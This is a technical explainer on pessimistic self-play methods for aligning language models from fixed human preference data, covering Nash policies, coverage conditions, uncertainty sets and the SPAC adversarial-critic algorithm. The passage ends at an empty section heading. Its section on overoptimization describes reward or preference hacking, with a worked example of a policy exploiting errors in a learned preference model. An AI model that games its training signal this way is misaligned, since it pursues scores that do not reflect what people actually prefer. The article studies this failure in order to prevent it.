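# Pessimistic self-play algorithms for aligning language models from fixed preference data

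## What problem do pessimistic self-play algorithms solve?

Pessimistic self-play algorithms fine-tune a language model on a fixed set of human judgements about which of two responses is better. They are a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a model trained to continue text into a useful assistant. In self-play, the language model competes against its own responses and is rewarded for those that would win a comparison. People can't label every comparison that comes up during training, so a second model, fitted to the human judgements, predicts the winner. Its predictions are good for responses similar to the labelled ones but can be badly wrong for others, and training tends to push the language model towards responses where the predictions are unreliable. A pessimistic algorithm counters this by assuming an outcome unfavourable to the language model wherever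 the labelled data leave the winner uncertain.

### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, written here as π(y) for a response y, with the prompt omitted. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how preference data are usually collected. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations to get the reference policy π_ref. They then sample pairs of responses to each prompt, and human labellers mark the better response in each pair. Each comparison gives a triple of the prompt, the winner y_w and the loser y_l. The distribution that produced the responses is called the data policy. It is often the reference policy, but a team that reuses a public dataset may not have access to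 the model that produced the responses.

The labels measure the preference function p(y, y'), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. By definition p(y, y') = 1 − p(y', y), so any response scores 1/2 against itself. A preference model is a learned estimate of this function that takes both responses as input. Developers usually obtain it by fine-tuning a language model to minimize the average of −log p(y_w, y_l) over the dataset, which makes the recorded labels as likely as possible.

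Most RLHF systems have added an assumption here. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a scalar reward r(y) and that

p(y, y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response whose reward is higher by 1 then wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. Under this assumption, a developer needs only a reward model, which scores one response at a time, and can train the policy to increase the expected reward of its responses. The training objective normally subtracts a penalty β·KL(π‖π_ref), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

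### Why preferences can cycle

Scalar rewards put all responses in a single order, but people's combined preferences may not have one, even when each person's do. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three responses. One person ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂ from best to worst, another y₂, y₃, y₁, and another y₁, y₂, y₃. Two of the three people prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but the argument doesn't require them to.

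General preferences are preferences that are not assumed to come from an underlying reward. For example, suppose that among three responses, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. No reward function fits these preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons on each pair gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% win probability for every pair. No single response is best either, since each one loses to one of the others 70% of the time.

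But a policy can randomize. If it chooses A, B and C with probability one third each, its win rate against A is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5, and by symmetry its win rates against B and C are also 0.5. Any other mixture wins less than half the time against at least one of the three. With probabilities a, b and c, the win rate is 0.5 + 0.2(c − b) against A, 0.5 + 0.2(a − c) against B and 0.5 + 0.2(b − a) against C, and these are all at least 0.5 only if a = b = c.

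### The preference game and the Nash policy

The example generalizes into a game. Two players each pick a policy, π and π', and each receives its win rate against the other, where p(π, π') stands for the average of p(y, y') over responses drawn from the two policies. One player's gain is the other's loss, because the two win rates add up to 1. This is the preference game. Its equilibrium, the Nash policy, solves

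max over π of min over π' of p(π, π').

Because both players face the same game, the value of this expression is 1/2, so the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every rival. This policy is also called the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) traces the concept to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The paper notes that a minimax winner always exists and that it coincides with the reward-maximizing policy whenever a reward explains the preferences.

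A small change in the data can change a reward-maximizing policy much more than it changes the Nash policy. Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.72 rather than 0.7. A Bradley–Terry fit to balanced data now ranks A first, so a policy that simply maximizes reward always answers A, which loses to C in 70% of comparisons. The Nash policy barely changes, giving A and B a probability of about 0.323 each and C about 0.355. Munos and colleagues make the same point with a population of three types, where a tiny change in the share of one type switches the reward maximizer from one response to another while the equilibrium shifts smoothly.

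Practical versions of the game usually include the KL penalty for both players, with payoff p(π, π') − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π'‖π_ref). Munos and colleagues prove that this regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. The guarantee of at least one half then applies to the penalized payoff, so the raw win rate against some rivals may fall below one half. Regularization can also separate the goals of maximizing expected reward and beating other policies, which otherwise agree under Bradley–Terry preferences. Munos and colleagues construct a Bradley–Terry example in which, under a constraint on the available policies, the policy with the highest expected reward loses 49 to 50 to another permitted policy.

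### Self-play with one model

Swamy and colleagues prove that solving the two-player game requires training only one model, which avoids the extra memory and instability that adversarial training is known for. If two copies of a policy start out identical and follow the same update rule, they face the same learning problem because p(y, y') = 1 − p(y', y). They therefore make the same move and remain identical after every round, which makes the second copy redundant.

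Concretely, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them in pairs, and each response gets its share of wins as a reward. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, write the idealized update from round t to round t + 1 as

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(p(y, π_t)/η),

where p(y, π_t) is the win rate of response y against the current policy and η sets the step size (a larger η means a smaller step). Responses that beat the policy's typical output gain probability. The rest lose it.

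On the 0.7 cycle, the uniform mixture does not change, since all three responses have win rate 0.5 against it. If the policy instead starts with half the probability on A and a quarter each on B and C, the win rates against it are 0.50 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.55 for C, so C grows and B shrinks. Once C has overtaken A, B has an above-average win rate and begins to recover. B's growth then raises A's win rate, and the policy circles the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues therefore give a guarantee for the average policy, which is the mixture of all policies from all rounds. It approaches the Nash policy if the update rule's accumulated regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

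Deploying an average of many language models is awkward, so a developer would rather keep only the last one. Munos and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the last iterate in the regularized game by having the policy play against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also proves last-iterate convergence for a simple self-play gradient method, though its analysis suggests that the method's stability may be limited.

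### The DPO identity

Many later methods avoid reinforcement learning altogether by means of an identity that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Take the regularized objective, expected reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref). It has an exact maximizer:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

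r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

A reward is thus a log-ratio of two policies plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference, so the policy can be fitted directly to the labels by minimizing −log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]). The trained policy defines an implicit reward, so there is no separate reward model.

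The Bradley–Terry assumption is needed only to model the probability of a label as the sigmoid of a reward difference. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it also holds for the self-play update. Replacing π_ref with π_t, the reward with the win rate p(y, π_t), and β with η gives η log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = p(y, π_t) − η log Z_t. For any two responses, the difference between their scaled log-ratios therefore equals the difference between their win rates, whether or not preferences cycle. This lets methods such as Direct Nash Optimization take a self-play step by minimizing a simple loss.

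### How optimization exploits a fitted preference model

Everything so far has treated p as known, but in practice the algorithm has only an estimate from a limited dataset. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, stress that such estimates are unreliable on responses outside the data. Using pairs instead of scalar rewards does not solve this problem. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which policy produced the data, and would not depend on the policy at all with unlimited data and a perfect fit. They concede that with finite data, the model's accuracy on a pair of responses varies with how many similar comparisons the dataset contains.

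Self-play can turn one local error into a general failure within a few rounds. For example, suppose the 0.7 cycle also includes a response D that almost never appears in the data. People would prefer D only 20% of the time against each of the others, but the preference model estimates 90%. The policy starts with 1% on D and 33% on each of A, B and C, and the update uses η = 0.1. In every round, D's learned win rate is 0.4 higher than that of each other response, so the update multiplies the odds of D by e⁴, or about 55.

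| Rounds of self-play | Probability of D | Learned win rate against a uniform mixture of A, B and C | True win rate against the same mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 97% | 0.89 | 0.21 |

In overoptimization, also commonly called reward hacking or preference hacking, the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) call this a counterfactual problem in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, because the dataset contains no information about what would happen if the policy gave responses that the data policy rarely gave. It differs from ordinary overfitting because a preference model could predict held-out labels from the same dataset very well and still be wrong about those responses.

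The effect is well documented for reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that true quality could be measured. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance. The effect also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits a curve of the same form to the win rates of policies trained with direct losses, as judged by GPT-4.

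Collecting more labels helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain over the starting policy grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The paper derives this law in a stylized model with independent, normally distributed rewards, then tests it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxy models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explains 97% to 99% of the variance in these tests. If it holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by a factor of only about 1.4, and raising K much beyond log M adds only a risk of overoptimization. The setting is reward-based, so it is unclear how far the numbers carry over to pairwise preference models.

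A better-tuned KL penalty may also not be enough. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but Gupta and colleagues point out that it does not measure how certain the preference model is about where the policy has moved to. A strong penalty therefore blocks well-supported improvements along with spurious ones.

### Coverage and pessimism

Coverage is how well the data policy, π_data, represents the responses that another policy, π, would produce. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient, the average of π(y)/π_data(y) over responses y drawn from π. The coefficient is near 1 when the data resemble π's responses and large when π tends to produce responses that are rare in the data.

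An example with four responses, a₀ to a₃, under Bradley–Terry preferences illustrates the problem. The data policy produces a₀ with probability 1/2, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise, where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. A policy that always answers a₀ has a coverage coefficient of 2, while one that always answers a₁ has 2n. Only two reward functions are possible. Both give a₀ a reward of 1/2 and a₃ a reward of 0, but one gives a₁ a reward of 1 and a₂ a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. For large n, about 13% of datasets contain neither a₁ nor a₂. The two reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and an algorithm that picks the wrong function and maximizes it will choose a response whose true reward is 0.

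A pessimistic algorithm keeps an uncertainty set of all the preference or reward functions that fit the dataset almost as well as the best fit, and scores each policy by the function in the set that is least favourable to it. In the four-response example, both reward functions are in the set. The worst case is 1/2 for a₀ and 0 for every other single response, so a pessimistic algorithm that must commit to one response picks a₀. In the example with D, suppose that preference functions giving D anywhere from a 10% to a 95% chance of beating the others all fit about equally well. A pessimistic update uses the 10%, and D's share drops from 1% to about 0.02% in one round.

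The drawback of this protection is that the pessimistic policy would have avoided D even if D had been the best response. The usual defence is that the data could not have justified choosing it. Huang and colleagues measure the benefit by how many comparisons an algorithm needs. When preferences come from a reward, a pessimistic algorithm can match any comparison policy that the data cover well, however poorly they cover everything else. Theorists call this requirement on the data single-policy coverage. Algorithms that trust the best fit generally need all-policy coverage, meaning data that represent every policy the training might reach, which is infeasible for a language model.

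The obvious pessimistic objective for a preference game trains the policy against both the worst-case rival policy and the worst-case preference function in the uncertainty set. Gupta and colleagues show that this objective works poorly when the data have systematic gaps. They also observe that pessimism breaks the symmetry between players that single-model self-play relies on.

### What counts as offline

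Papers use the word "offline" in more than one way, and the difference affects both cost and guarantees. Some methods do no sampling at all. Basic DPO, for example, computes its loss from stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the policy generates nothing during training. Other methods sample new responses from the policy but score them with a preference model trained only on the stored labels. Some fit that model once, whereas Gupta and colleagues keep updating it during training, against the policy's current choices. A third group collects new labels each round, either from people or from a stronger model. Rosset and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 judge new samples in every iteration.

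Here, "offline" refers to the first two arrangements, because neither uses new labels to correct the preference model. Rosset and colleagues use the term only for methods that never sample from the policy, which would exclude much of pessimistic self-play. New labels reduce overoptimization, since a judge who sees D losing will record it, but Huang and colleagues note that gathering such feedback is costly and impractical in many settings.

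## Why is pessimism harder with pairwise preferences than with rewards?

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) summarizes the pessimism principle as "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." With rewards, a worse world is simply one in which the policy's responses receive lower rewards. "Worse" is ambiguous with pairwise preferences, because any change in the preferences that hurts one player of the preference game helps the other. A pessimistic algorithm therefore has to choose which player to be pessimistic for.

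### The pessimistic preference game

The natural choice is to side against the policy that the developer wants to deploy. This gives the objective

max over π of min over π' of min over p in P of [p(π, π') − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π'‖π_ref)],

where P is the uncertainty set. The ordinary preference game has only the first two operations. The third lets an adversary choose the preference function after seeing both policies.

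Gupta and colleagues define the uncertainty set by likelihood. Let L(p) be the usual training loss, the average of −log p(y_w, y_l), and let p̂ be the best fit. Then P contains every preference function p with

L(p) ≤ L(p̂) + c.

The tolerance c must be large enough for P to include the true preference function p*. The policy's true win rate is then at least as high as its pessimistic score, which is the worst-case win rate over P.

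The tolerance c gives the adversary more freedom on pairs that occur less often in the data. Suppose every comparison in a dataset is between A and B, and A wins 70% of them. With c = 0.02, the set then contains win probabilities from about 0.60 to 0.79. If the same pair makes up only 1% of the dataset, and the preference function fits the other 99% as well as possible, the same tolerance allows any win probability from about 0.02 to above 0.999. If the pair never occurs, the adversary can pick any number from 0 to 1. A neural preference model has less freedom, since changing its prediction for one pair also changes its predictions for similar pairs.

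### Why one policy can no longer play itself

Single-model self-play works because the two players' win rates add up to 1. Worst-case win rates don't. Write w(π, π') for the lowest value of p(π, π') over the uncertainty set. The lowest value of p(π', π) is 1 minus the highest value of p(π, π'), so

w(π, π') + w(π', π) = 1 − [highest p(π, π') − lowest p(π, π')].

Two policies' worst-case win rates against each other sum to 1 minus the width of the range of win rates that the data allow. If the data provide no information about how the two policies compare, each has a worst-case win rate of 0 against the other. Optimizing the policy and optimizing its rival are therefore different problems, and Gupta and colleagues note that the optimal strategies for the two generally differ.

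Training the policy against an exact copy of itself would also remove the pessimism. Every preference function gives p(π, π) = 1/2, so the adversary can't lower the policy's score by choosing a different preference function. Practical methods therefore need a second player that differs from the policy, such as the running average of past policies in P3O, the algorithm that Gupta and colleagues build on their theory.

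Without regularization, the same identity limits a pessimistic policy's guaranteed win rate to 1/2, because the rival can always copy the policy. The guarantee can be much lower when the rival can use responses that the data don't cover.

### An example with one unseen response

Gupta and colleagues show this with three responses and no regularization (β = 0). The data make it certain that y₁ beats y₂, so p(y₁, y₂) = 1 for every function in the uncertainty set. No comparison involves y₃, so p(y₁, y₃) and p(y₂, y₃) can each be anything from 0 to 1.

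Always answering y₁ seems sensible. To find the optimal policy under the pessimistic objective, let a, b and c be the probabilities that the policy chooses y₁, y₂ and y₃ (c no longer denotes the tolerance). We only need to consider rivals that always give the same response, because for any fixed preference function, the policy's result against a mixed rival is an average of its results against these.

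- Against y₁, the policy wins half the time when it answers y₁ and never when it answers y₂. In the worst case y₃ also always loses to y₁, which leaves a win rate of a/2.
- Against y₂, the worst case is that y₃ always loses, which leaves a + b/2.
- Against y₃, the worst case is that y₁ and y₂ always lose, so the policy wins only when it also answers y₃ and the tie goes its way. This gives c/2.

The second number is never smaller than the first, so the guaranteed win rate is the smaller of a/2 and c/2. Since a + c is at most 1, the guarantee can't exceed 1/4, and only the policy (1/2, 0, 1/2) reaches it.

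| Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Worst case against y₁ | Worst case against y₂ | Worst case against y₃ | Guarantee, any rival | Guarantee, rival can't use y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

So an objective designed to keep the policy away from unfamiliar responses makes it give the unfamiliar y₃ half the time. This happens because answering y₃ is the only sure way to avoid losing every comparison with a rival that answers y₃.

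The hedge protects against worst cases that can't all be true at once. The calculation assumes that y₁ always beats y₃ when the rival plays y₁, and that y₃ always beats y₁ when the rival plays y₃. Each assumption on its own is consistent with the data, but no single preference function satisfies both.

If the rival can't use y₃, the guarantee is the smaller of a/2 and a + b/2, which is always a/2. The best policy is then to answer y₁ every time, which guarantees a win rate of 1/2. The policy may still use y₃, but doing so wouldn't improve the guarantee, since y₃ might lose to everything and no longer serves as a defence.

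What the hedge costs depends on the true preferences. Let q be the true value of p(y₁, y₃). A policy that always answers y₁ faces y₁ half the time and y₃ half the time, so it beats the hedged policy with probability

1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · q = 1/4 + q/2.

This probability is 3/4 if people always prefer y₁ to y₃, and 1/2 if they are indifferent. Gupta and colleagues give it as 1/2 + γ/2 with γ = p*(y₁, y₃), but that can't be right as written, since γ = 1 would mean that y₁ always wins even though it faces itself half the time. The formula is correct if γ = p*(y₁, y₃) − 1/2.

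They also say that the pessimistic solution can be arbitrarily bad compared with a policy that the data cover. With one unseen response, the pessimistic policy loses at most 3/4 of the time, but this limit rises with the number of unseen responses, k. By the same reasoning as before, the policy must spread its probability evenly over y₁ and all k unseen responses, which guarantees it a win rate of only 1/(2(k + 1)). With nine unseen responses, it gives an unseen response 90% of the time. If people always prefer y₁ to these responses, y₁ beats the policy 95% of the time. A language model has far more than nine unseen responses.

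### Why rewards avoid the problem

With rewards, the worst case for an unseen response such as y₃ is a very low reward. This lowers the value only of policies that use y₃, so the learned policy avoids it.

Rewards still involve an implicit comparison. A Bradley–Terry reward is determined only up to an added constant, so some baseline has to set its zero point. Huang and colleagues, for instance, analyse a pessimistic objective that subtracts the average reward of the reference policy. That policy acts as a fixed opponent. When it also produced the data, its responses are all of a kind that labellers have seen. In the preference game, the opponent can change and may choose responses that the data doesn't cover.

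Gupta and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that general preferences can be non-transitive, as in a cycle, but the problem in their example can arise without one. Suppose preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model in which y₁ has a much higher reward than y₂, while the reward of y₃ could be far above or far below both. A policy trained on the pessimistic game would still divide its probability almost equally between y₁ and y₃, because an opponent that can choose any response is enough to cause the problem. With a reward model, the developer can avoid this problem by dropping the game and maximizing the pessimistic reward directly, but general preferences provide no reward to maximize.

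Some empirical evidence supports the claim that pessimism is sufficient in the reward case. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on an ordinary reward model and on one fine-tuned to be pessimistic, each with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model was vulnerable to reward hacking. With the pessimistic one, training found good policies at a large KL divergence from the reference policy, which a penalty would have excluded.

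In the preference game, a KL penalty restrains the rival only if it is strong. Suppose the reference policy gives y₃ with probability 1% and y₁ and y₂ with probability 49.5% each, and the trained policy always answers y₁. By the same algebra as in the DPO identity, the rival's best response is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(−p(π, y)/β). If the adversary assumes that y₃ always beats y₁, the rival plays y₃ more than 99% of the time at β = 0.05, about 75% at β = 0.1 and about 19% at β = 0.2. The objective uses the same β for both players, so a penalty strong enough to keep the rival away from y₃ also keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy.

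### Unilateral coverage

Cui and Du (2022) studied the pessimistic game with finitely many actions, and Ye and colleagues extended it to preference models in *Online Iterative RLHF with General Preference Model* (2024). Gupta and colleagues summarize these results as showing that the pessimistic solution converges to the optimal policy if and only if the data satisfy a condition called unilateral coverage. The data must allow a reliable comparison between the solution π and every possible response y, which means that p(π, y) stays within a narrow range as p varies over the uncertainty set P. The condition is called "unilateral" because one player may deviate to anything while the other stays at the solution.

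No policy satisfies this condition in the three-response example. If a policy answers y₃ with probability c, its win rate against y₃ can be anywhere from c/2 to 1 − c/2, a range of width 1 − c. Its win rate against y₁ has a range of width c. These widths sum to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

This condition can't realistically be met for long text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible sequences of 100 tokens, and the guarantee requires a reliable comparison with every one. A preference model doesn't need a label for each sequence, because it can generalize between similar texts, but a dataset of answers from a few chat models gives it little basis for judging text unlike anything those models write. Gupta and colleagues argue that preference data cover only a tiny part of the space of responses, and that a relaxed coverage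 condition from Zhang and colleagues (2023) fails in their example too. They add that nobody had tested the unrestricted objective in experiments, because it is very hard to optimize and has no obvious practical approximation.

### A limit that applies to every algorithm

Single-policy coverage is enough in the reward case, but Huang and colleagues prove that it is not enough for general preferences. Even when the data cover a Nash policy well, no algorithm can guarantee that the policy it learns will be close to a Nash policy.

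A game with four responses, E, F, G and H, shows why. The data policy gives E and F with probability 1/2 each and never gives G or H. People are indifferent between E and F. The other preferences differ between two possible worlds.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| G | ties with E, always beats F and H | always loses to E, F and H |
| H | always loses to E, F and G | ties with F, always beats E and G |
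| A Nash policy | always answer E | always answer F |

In both worlds, the data cover a Nash policy well, since a policy that always answers E, or always answers F, has a coverage coefficient of 2. But the dataset contains only comparisons among E and F, which look the same in both worlds, so an algorithm's choice can't depend on which world is real.

Suppose the algorithm picks a policy with probabilities e, f, g and h. In the first world, the policy's win rate against G is e/2 + g/2. In the second, its win rate against H is f/2 + h/2. These add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or less. Whatever policy the algorithm picks, a single response beats it at least 75% of the time in one of the two worlds, even with a billion comparisons and unlimited computing power.

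A Bradley–Terry reward rules out this problem. If people are indifferent between E and F, the two responses have the same reward, so no third response can tie with one and always beat the other. An unseen response may still be better than both, but it is better by the same amount, so the algorithm loses nothing by choosing either over the other.

The theorem does not rule out guarantees under stronger assumptions about the data. Huang and colleagues give one for an iterative, self-play version of their χPO algorithm, under a "local" coverage condition that is stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than unilateral coverage. Another option is to keep the weak assumption about the data and accept a weaker guarantee for the policy.

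### Restricting the rival

Gupta and colleagues take the second option. They keep the pessimistic game but allow the rival to choose only from a set of covered policies:

max over π of min over covered π' of min over p in P of [p(π, π') − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π'‖π_ref)].

The solution is the restricted pessimistic equilibrium, written π̂ below. In the three-response example, it always answers y₁.

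With more than a handful of responses, "covered" needs a definition that doesn't involve listing them. The one that Gupta and colleagues use says that plausible preference functions may not disagree much more about covered policies than they do about the data. Formally, for any two covered policies π and π' and any two functions p₁ and p₂ in P,

E[(p₁(y, y') − p₂(y, y'))²] for y from π and y' from π' ≤ C · E[(p₁(y, y') − p₂(y, y'))²] for y and y' from π_data.

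A larger value of C, which is at least 1, admits more rivals under the definition. For example, the condition holds among all policies that make no response more than √C times as likely as the data policy does. With C = 4, these policies can at most double the probability of any response, and they can never use a response to which the data policy gives probability zero.

The guarantee also depends on ε, an upper bound on the average disagreement |p₁(y, y') − p₂(y, y')| between any two functions in P when both responses come from the data policy. It measures how precisely the dataset pins down preferences on familiar responses. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for every covered policy π,

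p*(π̂, π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε).

The proof compares π̂ with the policy that is the equilibrium among covered policies under p*. That policy's true win rate against every covered policy is at least 1/2. The other functions in P differ little from p* on covered policies, so its worst-case win rate is also close to 1/2. π̂ has the highest worst-case win rate of any policy, so its worst case is at least as good. Because P contains p*, the true win rate of π̂ is no lower than its worst case.

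The bound gives the following minimum win rates against covered policies.

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 30% | 44% | 48% |
| C = 4 | 10% | 37% | 46% |
| C = 100 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 30% |

These values of ε are hard to achieve. Estimating a single win probability near 1/2 from n comparisons leaves a typical error of about 0.5/√n, so an error of 0.001 takes around 250,000 comparisons of the same pair. But the bound can be tightened. The proof uses the Hellinger distance, which doubles the term subtracted from 1/2. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the square of a difference between them never exceeds its absolute value, and using this fact directly gives 1/2 − √(Cε). With C = 4 and ε = 0.001, the minimum rises from 37% to 44%.

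The proof makes two assumptions that usually don't hold when training a language model. First, it requires a convex class of policies, meaning that any probabilistic mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. A neural network of fixed size generally can't represent such mixtures exactly, and Huang and colleagues call this kind of convexity assumption unrealistic for language models when they criticize other pessimistic methods. Second, the proof leaves out the KL terms, so it covers the game with β = 0, whereas practical training usually keeps the KL penalty.

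Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in small games with three responses, where they could search over the policy, the rival and the preference function by brute force. They varied the data policy's probability of giving y₃ from 0% to 20% and measured each solution's lowest win rate against the covered responses. They restricted the rival with a penalty that draws it towards the data policy, rather than with a hard limit. In a game where the true Nash policy gives y₃ only 10% of the time, the restricted version did consistently well, particularly when y₃ was very rare in the data. When y₃ was a good response, a method without pessimism could do better, since a few comparisons might be enough to reveal its quality. They therefore recommend the restricted version as a safe default when the true preferences are unknown.

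The guarantee doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the two results concern different rivals. The theorem is about approaching a Nash policy, which has to hold up against every response, including unseen ones, to which the bound doesn't apply. In the four-response game, the covered policies are the mixtures of E and F. With enough data to establish that E and F tie, ε is 0, and the policy that gives each response half the time wins half its comparisons with every covered rival, as the bound requires. But it wins only 25% of the time against G in the first world and against H in the second.

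## How does self-play against an adversarial critic work?

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, which gives every response a scalar reward, training can be pessimistic without a rival policy. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in an algorithm called SPAC, which is designed to find the policy with the highest true reward rather than a Nash policy. During training, the policy plays against a critic, a reward function that rates the policy as low as it can while still fitting the labels.

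### One round of training

In round t, the critic is the reward function f that minimizes

Gap(f, π_t) + λ·Loss(f).

Loss(f) is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, the average of −log σ(f(y_w) − f(y_l)) over the stored comparisons. Gap(f, π_t) is the average reward that f gives to fresh samples from the current policy, minus the average reward it gives to responses from the reference policy, which in the theory also produced the stored pairs. Minimizing the gap lowers the current policy's reward relative to the reference policy's, and the weight λ determines how far the critic may depart from the preference labels to do so.

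The policy then takes a step towards the responses that the critic rates highly:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(f_t(y)/η).

This kind of step is called mirror descent. It is the self-play update from the preference game, with the critic's reward replacing the win rate. After T rounds, SPAC returns the uniform mixture of all its policies, which picks one of them at random for each prompt.

A small example shows how the two steps interact. Suppose the reference policy answers A or B with probability 1/2 each, every stored comparison is between A and B, and A wins 70% of them. Let a be the current policy's probability of answering A, and let d = f(A) − f(B). The gap is then (a − 1/2)·d, and setting the derivative of the critic's objective to zero gives

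σ(d) = 0.7 − (a − 1/2)/λ.

The critic lowers its estimate of A's win probability as the policy answers A more often. If the policy always answers A, the critic's estimate is 0.65 with λ = 10. With λ = 1 the estimate is 0.2, which contradicts the data, and the policy moves back towards B. The policy and critic reach equilibrium when the critic rates A and B equally, which happens when the policy answers A with probability a = 0.5 + 0.2λ. With λ = 0 the policy matches the reference policy, and with λ = 1 it answers A 70% of the time. From λ = 2.5 upwards it always answers A, which is the best policy.

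If there is also a response D that never occurs in the data, changing f(D) doesn't affect the label loss, but lowering f(D) reduces the gap whenever the policy gives D any probability. The critic therefore gives D the lowest reward allowed, and the policy stops producing it.

### On-average pessimism

Earlier algorithms with guarantees for offline preference data used pointwise pessimism. They estimated a lower bound f on the true reward r*, so that f(y) ≤ r*(y) for every response y. Ji and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to construct such a bound efficiently for a large neural network.

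On-average pessimism requires only that the critic does not overrate the current policy as a whole:

E[f(y)] ≤ E[r*(y)] for y drawn from π_t.

For example, suppose the policy answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and their true rewards are 1 and 0. A critic that gives A a reward of 0.8 and B a reward of 1.5 badly overrates B, but it values the policy at 0.87, below the true 0.9, which is good enough for the current round. If the policy then moves far enough towards B, the same critic would overrate the policy, so the algorithm has to choose a new critic in every round.

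The idea of training against an adversarial critic comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from logged actions and rewards. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained a policy against a critic that estimates long-run return. Their method, ATAC, has the same structure as SPAC, including the final mixture of policies. ATAC's data-fit term measures how well the critic's estimates agree with the logged rewards and with each other. SPAC replaces this term with the Bradley–Terry loss because preference data contain no rewards.

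ATAC measures the policy's value relative to the policy that collected the data, which Cheng and colleagues call relative pessimism. This ensures that the learned policy is at least as good as the data-collecting policy, whatever the weight on the data-fit term. The true value function is among the critic's options and fits the data perfectly, so the critic's estimate of the policy's advantage over the data-collecting policy never exceeds the true advantage. The data-collecting policy's estimated advantage over itself is exactly zero, so the policy that maximizes the estimate has a true advantage of at least zero. In one of their robotics-style control tests, ATAC improved on the data-collecting policy for weights from 0.01 to 10, while a version that used the policy's absolute value worked only in a narrow range.

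The same argument gives a weaker result for SPAC, because preference labels are noisy and some wrong reward function usually fits them slightly better than the true reward does. The critic's estimate can then exceed the truth by up to λ times this difference in fit. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so this overestimate still approaches zero as n grows, even if λ grows like √n.

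Later theoretical work also uses on-average pessimism. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) constructs a critic whose estimate of the current policy's value never exceeds the true value, without guaranteeing a lower bound for every state and action.

### Merging the critic into the policy

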